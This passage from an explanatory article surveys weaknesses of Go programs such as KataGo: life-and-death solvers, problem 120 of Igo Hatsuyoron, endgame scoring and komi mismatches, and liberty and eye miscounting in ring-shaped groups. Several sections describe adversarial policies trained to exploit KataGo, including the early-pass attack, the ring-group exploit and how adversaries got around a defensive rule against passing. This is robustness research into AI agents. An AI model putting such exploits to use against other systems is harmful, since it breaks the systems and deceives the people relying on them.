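In general, when the search refutes an attacker's move inside the zone of the refutation, it rules out only that move. If the move is outside the zone, the search also rules out every other remaining move outside it. Captures and the ban on suicide complicate this because a stone outside the zone can affect whether a move inside it is legal, so the search sometimes has to enlarge the zone.

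Kishimoto and Müller (2005) built an older solver, Tsumego Explorer, for enclosed problems. It outperformed GoTools, the best such program of the previous 15 years, but a person had to mark the area to search. Other older methods had the attacker pass first to find out which points mattered. Passing is usually a bad move, so this wastes effort whenever it fails to narrow the search. Relevance-zone search can try the attacker's strongest moves first and work out afterwards which of them were irrelevant.

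### From 0 to 83 of 106 problems

A strong Go network may not be good at guiding a proof. AlphaZero's training rewards a win in 200 moves as much as a win in 20, but a slow win makes the solution tree much larger. Shih and colleagues therefore used a training method called Faster to Life. Their value network estimates the chance of reaching unconditional life within each number of moves from one to 30, so the search can prefer quick solutions.

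They tested the combinations on 20 problems on a 7×7 board and 106 full-board problems from *Life and Death Dictionary*, a 1987 book by the professional Cho Chikun. Each program had five minutes per full-board problem.

| Program | 7×7 problems solved, of 20 | Full-board problems solved, of 106 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary AlphaZero-type network | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with relevance zones | 5 | 36 |
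| Faster to Life network | 3 | 6 |
| The same, with relevance zones | 20 | 68 |
| Tsumego Explorer | not tested | 11 |

The ordinary network, from ELF OpenGo, scored zero on the full board because about 150,000 simulations were never enough to finish a proof when the attacker could play anywhere. It may still have found the right first move in some problems. With relevance zones, the same network proved 36 answers.

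The solver improved again, from 68 solved problems to 83, when it began to reuse its results. Shih, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table*, stored each solved zone as a pattern. The table can match a solved corner even if the stones elsewhere have changed, whereas an ordinary table helps only when the whole board recurs. Only about 2% of lookups found a match, but each match let the solver skip an entire branch of the search.

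In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) then examined the solvers' results. An amateur 6 dan picked seven of the 83 problems for close study. In two of them, the proof depended on points surprisingly far from the original stones. One was a three-stone problem that experienced players don't find difficult, but a person marking the search area correctly by hand would have had to include part of the upper right.

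In two other problems, the solver proved an answer that differs from the book's. In one, the answers differ mainly because the goals do. Cho's book rejects the solver's move because it gives up two stones and lives with less territory, while the solver checks only whether the group lives. In the other, more interesting problem, the book describes White's first move as difficult and gives a single correct answer, but the solver found another that works, by extending two stones on the left and then attacking from the inside.

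When a test scores programs against a book, a program can lose marks for a correct move if the answer key is incomplete. Bai and colleagues tried to prevent this by listing equivalent first moves and having people check the answers with KataGo's help, though such checks are weaker than a proof.

### Ishi-no-shita: playing where the stones used to be

The network made its most striking errors in problems called ishi-no-shita, "under the stones". In these problems, a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays on the points left empty to capture some of the capturing stones. A person who stops reading at the first capture will think the group is dead.

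In one problem from Cho's book, Black can live by two different sequences of this kind. The network's values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After a key move in the solution, the network gave White a value of 0.99, although Black was winning. In the next position, it gave Black a value of −0.61, again wrongly favoring White.

In a second problem, which also appears in the Chinese classic *Xuanxuan Qijing*, White must sacrifice three stones in the corner. In one variation Black captures four white stones. White then plays into the space and has two ways to live, so if Black takes one, White takes the other. The network gave White's correct first move a prior of 11%, its second highest, but badly misjudged the result, giving Black a value of 0.99.

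The search corrected both errors. In the second problem, Black's value ended at −0.95. To prove the answers, the solver with the pattern table needed 46,557 positions for the first problem and 22,992 for the second. With an ordinary table, it needed 522,342 and 251,137.

This is a small, specialised network, separate from KataGo, with five blocks and 64 channels. It learned from 2.5 million self-play games that started from 2,946 life-and-death problems. The strong KataGo networks are many times larger and were trained on far more Go, so we can't infer from the value of 0.99 what KataGo would give in the same position.

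Still, this network was trained only on life-and-death problems, so a lack of general training on them can't explain its errors. Shih and colleagues suggest that ishi-no-shita was too uncommon in the training problems. They propose adding more examples, but they did not test this. The network also produced near certainty for the wrong side here, whereas a value near zero might have prompted the search to look further.

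These errors don't meet the definition of a blind spot for the solver as a whole, since more search removed them. But the solver has an advantage over an ordinary Go program such as KataGo, because when it reaches unconditional life, it records an exact result that overrides the network's estimates further up the tree. KataGo's search can only outweigh a wrong value by averaging in better ones.

### Problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron

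The best-documented case of KataGo failing on rare shapes is a problem from 1713. It is number 120 of the 183 problems in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, which Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the head of the Inoue school of Go in Japan, compiled for the school's strongest students. The problem is often considered the hardest ever composed in Go. The position fills most of the board, and the solver must find the best result that both sides can reach, not just save a single group. The main line contains a very rare kind of standoff called a hanezeki, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later.

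In *Deep-Learning the Hardest Go Problem in the World*, a 2019 post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, Wu reported that all earlier programs, as well as KataGo's network from June of that year, had almost completely failed to understand the problem. Wu explained that the unusual shapes made the programs miss many of the key moves, and that the fights were so finely balanced that general knowledge about Go was too imprecise to judge them.

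Wu then trained KataGo on this one problem for a week with 28 GPUs. The training started from the June network, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, and used ordinary self-play, except that about 70% of the games began somewhere in problem 120. The other 30% were normal games, which kept the network from forgetting how to play.

Only one in six of the games on the problem began at its first move. The rest began at random points in variations that people had studied or that KataGo had come to rate best. Wu did this partly because nobody knew whether the program would find the important positions unaided. KataGo received only the stones in these positions, not the human verdicts on them. Before each game, the training set komi to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, with a little random variation. A one-point mistake would therefore lose the game, so the network had to learn exact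 play.

KataGo's preferred moves kept changing during the week, and it rediscovered many of the known variations. It did not find the guzumi, one of the strangest moves people had discovered in the main line, until the last few days. By the end it was sensitive to differences of a single liberty in the big fights. It confirmed most of the surprising human tactics and seemed to find a few mistakes in side variations.

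The best human line had ended with Black winning by 3 points. KataGo found three new moves and estimated that White would then win by 2 points, or at least by 1. The margin was uncertain partly because KataGo didn't yet support Japanese scoring, which can differ from area scoring by a point.

The trained network still made mistakes. In some variations, its estimates were far from the results it got by playing the line out, and it sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. The release notes for KataGo's *Igo Hatsuyoron 120 Special Net* advise users not to trust its score prediction on this problem, but to adjust komi and watch the winning chances instead.

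The extra week of training fixed KataGo's handling of one problem, but it added more than a third to the training time, since the whole June run had taken 19 days on similar hardware. Wu described the experiment as informal and left open whether a more general method, or one that needed less computation, could do the same. Wu also did not test whether KataGo would have learned the problem from its opening position alone, without the variations that people had supplied.

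Thomas Redecker, who had helped Wu, and two other amateurs continued the work. Their website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 reports that, after 11 months of further training, KataGo had "potentially solved" the problem by February 2022. The main line has 205 moves and ends with White winning by 1 point, or by 2 if White had captured a stone before the problem begins. According to Redecker's posts in the forum thread *The most difficult problem ever. Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2024), the only surviving copy of Dosetsu's book mentions a black stone captured earlier, which favours the 2-point result.

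KataGo settled on this line in less than four months and kept to it for the next seven, despite several attempts to make it explore alternatives. This is some evidence that the solution is correct, though according to the website, KataGo may have overlooked a crucial move.

In January 2025, after further training, Redecker reported in the same thread that several lines avoiding the main capturing race also seem to be valid solutions. They came from games between a 40-block network and a new 28-block one, which had learned from the older training data and caught up within about three months. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) follows one of these lines, in which the 28-block network has mostly trailed by 10 to 15 games in a continuing match. Even after years of work on a single position, one network can still misplay a variation that another handles better.

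### An easy board that KataGo loses

Problem 120 is hard for everybody, but the board of disconnected columns that Wang and colleagues built by hand is hard only for the program. Black wins by joining all the columns, which then surround and capture a large white group on the right. When the program played this position against itself, it lost 40% of its games as Black.

Neighbouring columns have two empty spaces between them, and White has to fill both to keep the columns apart. Black always has time to respond after White fills the first, so a beginner could carry out the plan without reading ahead.

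Wang and colleagues blame the length of the task. They compare it to cliff walking, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff and one wrong step ruins the attempt.

The length of the plan can't be the whole explanation. After Black ignores a threat, White needs only one more move to cut two columns apart, and even a short search reaches that move. But the white group's escape becomes clear only much later. KataGo can answer the threat reliably only if its value network recognises straight away that one broken link saves the group, and it may not do so on a board so unlike a real game.

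A test at different numbers of visits would help distinguish the two explanations, but the description of the experiment doesn't specify the network or the number of visits.

This board won't come up in a game, because KataGo would never let an opponent build it. KataGo also misjudges the life and death of the ring-shaped groups that Wang and colleagues' adversary exploits, but an opponent can produce that shape in game after game.

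## Counting points: endgames, scoring rules and passing too early

KataGo had trouble with the Australian tester's problem only when the result of the game didn't depend on it. Go programs also tend to disregard points that can't change the winner, because AlphaGo and most programs modelled on it learned only who had won each game, not by how much.

### Why programs give points away

AlphaGo sometimes played needlessly weak moves near the end of a game. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain this with a curve that turns a lead into a chance of winning:

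1 / (1 + e^(−β · L))

Here L is the expected lead in points, including komi, and β is larger when the lead is more certain.

For example, when β = 0.5, a player who leads by 2 points wins 73% of the time, and a mistake that costs one point lowers this to 62%. A search can easily detect a drop of that size. For a player who leads by 20 points, the same mistake lowers the chance of winning by only 0.003 percentage points. The value network's errors are much larger than that, so the search can hardly tell good moves from bad ones.

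The curve is just as flat on the losing side. When a program is 20 points behind, every move has about the same low estimated chance of winning, so the program has little basis for preferring moves that would keep the game close. This is a serious weakness in handicap games, where a weaker opponent starts with extra stones, because good moves would give that opponent chances to make mistakes.

When a program is ahead, a simple move that loses three points may be the surest way to win. Giving up points becomes dangerous if the program has overestimated its lead, because those points might have made up for the error. It also makes the program's play a poor example for people studying endgames.

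Morandin and colleagues expect that training on the final score instead would be unstable, because a single point can change the winner. Their program, SAI, still learns from wins and losses, but its network estimates the lead and β separately. Learning both requires balanced positions at many values of komi, so SAI's training starts some games from the middle of earlier ones and sets komi to the value that would make the position even.

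During play, SAI can calculate as if its lead were smaller than it is, which moves it back to the steep part of the win-probability curve, where each point makes more difference. At the extreme setting, it treats every position as even and plays for every point. SAI beat a professional-level player on a 9×9 board even after giving up six extra points, which is good evidence for the method, though only on a small board.

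### KataGo's score and ownership predictions

KataGo's network also predicts the score. One output estimates who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, and another gives a probability for each possible final margin.

Wu added these outputs mainly to speed up learning. Suppose a program loses because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't identify which part of the board caused the loss. When the program also learns to predict ownership, its largest errors appear on the points it misjudged. In a shortened training run without the two outputs, KataGo was 190 rating points weaker after the same amount of computing, the largest effect among the six changes that Wu tested.

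The search uses the predicted score too. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and then adds

0.4 · (2/π) · arctan((S − S₀) / 19)

where S is the final margin and S₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search. Close to S₀, an extra point adds about 0.013, as much as an increase of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of winning. In the example of the 20-point lead, this makes the point about 200 times as valuable as before. But KataGo still shouldn't risk 1% of its winning chances for it. The curve flattens further from S₀, so the search gains little by chasing a huge but unlikely profit.

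Wu included this term to make KataGo more useful for reviewing people's games and for playing with handicaps. Training with it requires a final score, so KataGo plays even hopeless training games to the end, with less search once one side is clearly losing. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo resigned such games.

### Twenty-two endgames with exact answers

Some endgames have exact solutions, so researchers can check a program's moves against perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

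The solver first identifies the stones and territory that are already safe, which leaves these boards divided into small areas that don't affect each other. It searches each area separately, works out how much a move there gains, and compares the gains. If one move is at least as good as every other, the solver can play it without searching the whole board. This lets it handle problems with solutions of more than 60 moves.

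Husna and Müller ran KataGo version 1.12.4 with the 18-block network b18c384nbt-s5832081920. This network was trained on about 11% more data than the June 2022 network that Wang and colleagues attacked, and it is much older than the transformers of 2026. Husna and Müller also tested it on a version of the problems with clearer boundaries, and on easier positions taken from perfectly played games and from simplified copies of problem C.11.

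| Positions | Number | Correct, no search | Correct, 100 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems, clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified copies of C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two rows look much better partly because many of those positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two.

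Doubling the search ten times, to 102,400 visits, steadily improved a small 6-block network's accuracy, but only to about 60% on the original problems. The 18-block network's accuracy rose at first and then fell. Each of the 22 problems is worth 4.5 percentage points, so a few changed answers can move the curve noticeably. Still, a thousandfold increase in search should have produced a clear improvement if KataGo had been close to solving these problems.

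In problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. KataGo suggested three other moves in different searches and never solved the problem, even with more than 200,000 visits. It gave White less than a 40% chance after every move, and beyond 25,600 visits it spent nearly all its search on F11, which loses.

KataGo went wrong in the opposite way on the version of C.11 with clearer boundaries. From about 1,600 visits, it chose P9, one of four winning moves, but with a longer search it switched to C5, a losing move. It had given the winning and losing moves almost equally high ratings, so its earlier choice of P9 was probably luck.

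KataGo, using 500 visits per move, also played matches against the solver. It kept the win in 90.8% of the matches that began from the perfect games and in all of those that began from the copies of C.11. The 90.8% rate is lower than KataGo's 98.3% accuracy on single moves because one wrong move anywhere in a match can lose it.

KataGo's winning moves are often not the best ones. In 345 of the positions based on C.11, one move gains at least as much as any other. With 100 visits, KataGo always chose a move that won, but it chose a move with the largest gain only 73.8% of the time. One would expect this from a program that mainly tries to win.

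### Corridors that differ by a sixteenth of a point

Husna and Müller found that KataGo made mistakes even in some simple endgames, especially those with several long corridors of similar value. A corridor is a narrow strip of territory that the opponent can enter from one end. In this one, the black walls (X) are safe, and White (O) can push in from the left.

```
 O X X X X X X
 O . . . . . X
 O X X X X X X
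```

If Black plays first at the entrance, Black keeps the other four points. If White plays there first, the corridor becomes one point shorter and the same choice comes up again. The corridor's value is the average of the two results.

A corridor with one empty point is worth nothing. A corridor with two empty points is worth half a point, the average of one and zero. With three empty points, Black can move to keep two points or White can move to leave a corridor worth half a point, so the average is 1¼. A move therefore gains ½ a point in a corridor of two, ¾ in a corridor of three, ⅞ in a corridor of four and 15/16 in a corridor of five. If nothing else is at stake, players should start with the longest corridor.

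The difference between a corridor of four and a corridor of five is only 1/16 of a point. No game ends with a margin of 1/16, so the difference matters only if it affects who gets the last point once the players have filled every corridor. In self-play, choosing the wrong corridor usually doesn't change the score, and when it does lose a point, that point rarely decides the game. Training therefore gives the network very little signal about the correct order.

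Search is a poor substitute for adding up the separate values of the areas, as the solver does, because the variations in each area multiply those in the others. The first moves in ten corridors can be played in more than 3.6 million orders, and the search may have to play everything out to see who wins. This difficulty would explain why KataGo often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best corridor, although Husna and Müller say they didn't run detailed enough experiments to establish the cause.

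These errors fit most of the definition of a blind spot, since they occur in a recognisable kind of position and persist even after a lot of search. But they usually lose only one point, and few amateurs would do better unless they had learned to calculate the values.

### One point between two sets of rules

A program that plays well can also lose a close game because it learned under different scoring rules. Under Japanese rules, players count the empty points they surround and the stones they capture, but not their stones on the board. The result normally matches area scoring if both players have placed the same number of stones. If Black placed the last stone, area scoring gives Black one point more.

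This matters most when the komi differs as well. On a 19×19 board, the players usually own all 361 points, so the margin under area scoring is almost always odd. Suppose Black leads by 7 under area scoring. With a komi of 7.5, White wins. Under Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5, the winner depends on who placed the last stone. If it was White, Black still leads by 7 and wins, but if it was Black, the lead is only 6 and White wins. A network trained under area scoring with a komi of 7.5 would predict a White win in both cases.

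In March 2017, DeepZenGo, a Japanese program by Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, lost as White to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting at the *World Go Championship 2017*. In *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*, Morawiecki (2017) reports that at one point in the endgame the program showed an 84% chance of winning, although it was already two or three points behind. Kato replied that the value network had been trained under Chinese rules, which use area scoring, with a komi of 7.5, but the game used Japanese rules with a komi of 6.5. The developers knew about the mismatch but had thought such close games too unlikely to make a correction urgent.

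Bill Spight suggested in *Predict the winner of World Go Championship 2017* (2017) that training with a komi of 7 would have been better. Games in which Black led by 7 points on the board would then be ties, and Black would win about half of them under the Japanese rules. The mismatch probably explains only part of the loss, since it is worth about one point and DeepZenGo was behind by more than that.

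The next day, the developers set komi to 5.5, which Kato thought worked well, but DeepZenGo lost to Park Junghwan of Korea after giving away points in the endgame. This time it did so because it treated three black stones as dead when White couldn't capture them. Later it seems to have thought a doomed white group was safe in a seki. Kato suspected that a deep search had caused this second mistake, because in later tests with two minutes per move the program always chose a normal move.

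DeepZenGo's half-point loss that October looks more like a counting error. A 6 dan player wrote in the *DeepZenGo thread* (2017) that the program would have won under Chinese rules and probably wasn't accounting for the Japanese rules used in the game. The player inferred this from the result, without confirmation from the developers.

After the loss to Mi, programmers on the mailing list discussed how to teach a network about komi. One suggested making komi part of the input. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, answered that the hard part was getting training games for each komi value. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* describes another method, in which the value network has several outputs, each for a different winning score, and the program uses the one that matches the komi.

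KataGo takes komi as an input and varies it during training. In Wu's 2020 description, komi in most games comes from a bell curve centered on 7 with a standard deviation of 1. In 5% of games the standard deviation is 10, which allows values from −23 to 37. KataGo also adjusts komi in some games with handicaps or unusual openings to make them fair. Later versions also vary the scoring method and pass the rules to the network. This should prevent DeepZenGo's mistake, but komi values far outside the usual range are still rare in training.

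KataGo's score estimates are not exact to the point either. According to the forum thread *A mysterious corner*, it put White ahead by 1.0 with a komi of 7.5 and by 1.2 in the same position with a komi of 6.5, although a smaller komi can't help White.

### How one stone can cancel a territory

After a game, people usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but a program that scores games automatically can't rely on such an agreement. Most computer Go uses the Tromp–Taylor rules, a strict form of area scoring in which an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. Under these rules, players have to prove that stones are dead by capturing them, as a contributor to the forum thread *Bug in KataGo 9x9* explains.

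On this 5×5 board, Black is X and White is O.

```
   A B C D E
 5 . . O X .
 4 . . O X .
 3 . X O X .
 2 . . O X .
 1 . . O X .
```

The black stone at B3 cannot make two eyes if White answers properly, so people would remove it. White would then have five stones and ten empty points, and Black would have five of each. White would win 15–10 before komi.

If both players pass without removing the black stone at B3, the nine empty points on the left form one region that touches both colors, so neither player scores it. White has only the five stones in column C. Black has six stones and five empty points, and wins 11–5. Leaving the stone at B3 on the board lowers White's score by ten points and raises Black's by one.

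White could have avoided this by playing A3, B2 and B4, which captures the stone. These moves don't lower White's score under area scoring, because White's stones count as much as the empty points they fill. Under Japanese rules, each would lower White's score by one point if Black passed in reply.

A single stone could erase Black's territory too. If White also had a stone at E3, Black's remaining empty points would touch both colours and the score would be 6–6, so White would win with any komi. Adam Gleave, one of Wang's co-authors, likewise observed in a Reddit discussion started by xutw21 that a single white stone in Black's corner would have given KataGo the win in one game.

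KataGo's version of the rules makes one exception, removing dead stones from territory surrounded by groups that pass Benson's test for unconditional life. White's wall doesn't pass that test here because the whole left side is a single region.

### The pass attack of 2022

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won by exploiting this rule. It took a small territory in one corner, left the rest of the board to KataGo, and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo scored almost nothing for its large territory.

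The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's June 2022 network playing without search. Its training took about 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of the computing used to train that network. It was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted an average win of 134.5 points, but it was about to lose by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted these results almost perfectly, so the task is not too hard for a neural network. Wang and colleagues think KataGo failed because its self-play games contained very few positions like these.

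Much cruder attacks worked to some extent. A program that placed random stones around the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. Most wins by these simple attacks came from komi, as in the 6–6 example. An older 20-block KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to the edge attack and to completely random play.

A little search stops the attack, because once the search tries a pass and then the opponent's pass, the game is over and the rules give an exact result without the value network. With 8 visits, KataGo still lost 88% of its games to an adversary that simulated its search exactly. With 16 visits it lost 8%, and from 32 visits on the adversary could no longer exploit it. The error therefore isn't a blind spot of the whole program, since 32 visits is far fewer than KataGo needs to surpass the best humans.

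### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players objected that KataGo had really won these games. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, several argued that a person would also have passed, and that the researchers had judged KataGo by rules it was never meant to play under.

One of the researchers replied that the games used the same rules as KataGo's training. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. Wang and colleagues add that no other set of rules was more common in its training.

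One critic objected, citing the exception for dead stones in safe territory, but withdrew the objection after checking the example games and finding that KataGo's surrounding groups didn't qualify. The critic concluded that KataGo had simply played badly in an unfamiliar position.

Another participant accepted that the network had made a mistake but doubted that it mattered. The positions closely resemble ones where passing is safe, rarely arise in real games, and cause no trouble once KataGo searches. Training the network to recognise them might use capacity it needs for ordinary play.

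The researchers' reply settles the question about the rules. But the critics were right that this attack posed almost no practical danger, because hardly anyone runs KataGo with so few visits. Wu reproduced the early passes when KataGo played without search, but even a tiny amount of search stopped them.

### A rule against passing

To block the attack, Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a fixed rule that it could pass only if it had no legal moves left outside its own completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength. With 2,048 visits per move, the protected version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

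The rule fails in some positions with a seki, where the only good move is to pass. In one example, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The protected version had to play into the seki, lost its stones there, and lost the game by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly. The rule also makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents.

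Wang and colleagues used the rule mainly to force their next adversary to find something other than early passes to exploit. The adversary found an attack on ring-shaped groups that also worked on KataGo without the rule.

KataGo's developers have made smaller fixes to the search. According to *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the notes to KataGo version 1.12.4, if the search tried a pass, the opponent's pass in reply could delay or prevent the correction of a badly misjudged position. The release added a workaround, described in the notes as "a crude hack". It also improved how the search distinguishes rules that require players to capture dead stones from rules that don't.

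A later release, described in KataGo's *Experimental Eval Cache, Bugfixes*, changed how the search corrects its own errors. When KataGo finds an error in one variation, it normally uses it to correct its estimates in others where the last move made the same local pattern. A pass has no location on the board and therefore no local pattern, so KataGo could mix up unrelated positions. It no longer applies the correction after a pass.

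## Counting the liberties and eyes of large groups

Strong programs sometimes miscount liberties, even though counting them is one of the first skills beginners learn. Issue 877 on Leela Zero's public bug tracker contains positions where the program doesn't notice that a large group is in atari, or that a move would leave it in atari.

Users encountered the problem in ordinary analysis. Pippen's forum thread *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ* (2019) began with moves that Leela Zero didn't recommend despite giving them more than an 80% chance of winning. moha suspected that a known defect involving ataris was the cause. Uberdude added that Leela Zero can show superhuman instinct after ten visits in one position, but in another, after more than a hundred visits, miss an atari that a near-beginner would usually see.

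Wu wrote in the same thread that neural networks can count the liberties of small groups without difficulty. A few layers are enough to cover a small group, and such groups appear in every training game. The difficult groups are large and "often sea-urchin-like", with arms in several directions. Information about a liberty at the end of one arm must pass through many layers to reach the end of another.

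### How far information travels along a group

Wu had studied this before creating KataGo. In 2018, under the name lightvector, he published notes on small networks trained to predict human moves. In one test position, the opponent had spoiled an eye at the lower end of a long group, which could still live by making an eye elsewhere. The network found the saving move when it was close enough to the spoiled eye, but not when Wu placed it further away, because the network had too few layers to carry the information that far.

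Wu tried two repairs. The first, chain pooling, takes a channel's largest value in a connected group and gives it to every stone in the group in one step. The network then found the saving move at any distance, but it won only 292 of 600 games against the old network, so it was no stronger overall.

The second repair, dilated convolution, lets part of each layer take input from points two or three spaces away instead of adjacent ones. A five-block network with this change solved three positions that an ordinary one got wrong. Two required an eye at the far end of a group, and the third was a race between two groups to capture each other, in which the opponent had just filled a distant liberty. In later matches with equal search, dilation added about 20 rating points, but two training runs of the same design can differ by roughly that much by chance. Dilation also made the network slower.

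Correcting the errors was possible but won hardly any extra games. Wu guessed that the positions might be too rare to matter, or that chain pooling might make the network worse at something else.

Wu described another experiment in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023). He trained networks too shallow to carry information across the whole board and looked at their ownership predictions along one large group. The networks predicted that stones near the eyes were safe, but their predictions became less certain further along the group, which shows that information about the eyes faded with distance. Connected stones always live or die together, so a network that treated the group as a unit would give them all the same prediction.

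### Two liberties that take three moves

Another reason a network might not learn an exact count is that strong players usually care less about the literal number of liberties than about how many moves the opponent would really need to capture the group. Wu calls this the number of fighting liberties. The diagram below shows a lower left corner that fits an example he gives, with Black as X and White as O.

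```
   A B C D E
 3 O O O O .
 2 X X X O .
 1 . X . . .
```

The black group has two liberties, the eye at A1 and the point C1. If White plays C1 first, that stone has only one liberty, at D1, and Black can capture it by playing there. White therefore has to play D1, then C1, then A1, which captures the group. Because the capture takes three moves, the group has three fighting liberties, although it has only two literal ones.

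A group's number of fighting liberties can also depend on which enemy group it is fighting. It might have six against one group and only four against another, because two of the extra moves matter in the first fight but not in the second. If a ko is involved, a whole number may not describe the situation.

Wu therefore expects a network to learn many overlapping rules of thumb for something like fighting liberties, rather than a general method for counting literal liberties. These rules almost always work, but they can interact in a huge number of ways, and training does little to correct mistakes in combinations that hardly ever occur.

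### What the liberty inputs changed

Leela Zero's network receives only the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts, which ordinary code can calculate exactly. In 2019, Wu reported in Pippen's thread that this input made blind spots about shortages of liberties "go away entirely", as far as he could tell. He still expected blind spots about clever tactical moves and the status of groups to remain.

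Wang and colleagues examined how their adversary's strategy changed during training. After about 220 million steps, well before it settled on ring-shaped groups, the adversary was regularly beating KataGo's June 2022 network, which was playing without search, by leaving one of its large groups short of liberties. The adversary gave up most of the board, let KataGo build the group, and surrounded it with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often made the decisive mistake by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary then captured both. Most of the captured groups were not rings.

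Two limits of the inputs to KataGo's network may explain this. The inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties but do not distinguish larger numbers, so the network has to estimate whether a group has five or nine. They also describe only the current position, so the network may receive correct input showing that a group has two liberties and still fail to predict that its own connecting move will leave the group with only one.

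Search helps with the second limit because every new position in the tree gets a fresh count. The adversary from that stage won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The error was therefore mainly in the network, and search usually corrected it. But the later attack on rings still worked when KataGo used millions of visits.

### A count that goes round in circles

Wu first noticed the problem with rings around 2020 or 2021, before anyone had built an adversary to exploit it. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, Wu proposed an explanation based on how a convolutional network carries information.

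Information moves from neighbour to neighbour, one layer at a time, and the network learns each step separately. Wu suggests that training naturally arrives at a simple scheme in which the network keeps a running count of liberties along the group, adding each stone's liberties to the count from one side and passing the total to the other. It keeps the counts for different directions separate, so a neighbour's liberties aren't sent back to it.

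This gives the right answer for a row of stones. Suppose five connected stones, a to e, have three liberties in total, next to a, c and e. Once the counts have had time to travel from one end to the other, each stone has this information:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own liberties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Count from the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Count from the right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
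| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

More steps change nothing, because stones a and e have no further neighbours to add liberties. The scheme also works for a group that branches like a tree, where a stone at a fork adds the counts from two arms and passes the sum down the third.

Now suppose that 24 stones form a closed ring, again with three liberties, and follow only the count that travels clockwise. After t steps, stone i passes on

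m(i, t) = f(i) + m(i − 1, t − 1)

where f(i) is the number of liberties next to stone i, stone i − 1 is the one before it, and every count starts at zero. After 24 steps, the count has collected each liberty once and reads 3, which is correct. But a ring has no last stone, and the count doesn't record which liberties it already includes. After 48 steps it reads 6, and after 72 steps it reads 9.

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from a network. A real network probably wouldn't use whole numbers or move the count at full speed. But a 40-block network with two convolutions in each block has 80 steps, enough for three laps of this ring.

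In Wu's design, KataGo's global pooling summarises the whole board at once. It doesn't produce a separate total for each group, so it doesn't obviously solve the counting problem.

A correct method would have to keep track of which stones and liberties it had already counted. Wu compares failing to do this with a common programming mistake, in which a program explores a set of connected points without keeping a list of those it has visited. The code is shorter without the list and works on a tree, but it circles endlessly on a loop. A Go network would need extra capacity to keep such a list, and large rings are too rare in self-play to make that worthwhile.

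Chain pooling, which takes the largest value in a group, might have avoided the double counting, because that value stays the same no matter how many times one goes around the group. Wu had tried chain pooling years earlier to solve a different problem.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye or a solid two-by-two block, cause no trouble. A few network layers can recognise these shapes directly, and they appear in practically every game. A contributor to the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* suggested that the error may need a ring that separates the board into two areas, both fairly big or containing many enemy stones. Nobody in that thread established how big the ring has to be.

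### One eye counted as two

The same scheme could pass along a count of eyes, and mistakes there would do more damage. A group with one eye is in danger, but if the count goes around the ring a second time, the network counts that eye twice. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes almost always live, regardless of what surrounds them, so a network that counts two eyes would likely treat the group as completely safe.

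Overcounting liberties has a less predictable effect. If a surrounded group has no eyes and all the enemy groups around it have two, it will die however many liberties it has, because its owner can't capture anything and the opponent has time to fill them all. A network could greatly overcount the liberties in this position and still judge it correctly. For this reason, and because a network only has to count eyes up to two, Wu advised researchers to look for the miscounting of eyes first.

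Sometimes a ring turns apparently worthless eyes into good ones. Players call an eye false if the stones around it belong to separate parts of a group that need the eye point to connect them. The opponent can threaten to capture one part, and the owner then has to fill the eye to save that part. In a ring, the two parts are also connected the long way round, so the owner may not have to fill the eye. Players call a group that lives with two such eyes a two-headed dragon.

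Wu notes in luigi's forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that rings often live anyway, because they have enough liberties or because their false eyes count as real ones. In those cases the faulty method gives the right answer, so training provides no signal to correct it.

### Breaking the ring with one stone

If this explanation is right, opening the ring should remove the error even if nothing else in the position changes. In the small schematic example below, White's stones fill the area outside the black group.

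```
 Closed ring     Broken ring
 X X X X X       X X X X O
 X . . O X       X . . O X
 X . O O X       X . O O X
 X . . . X       X . . . X
 X X X X X       X X X X X
```

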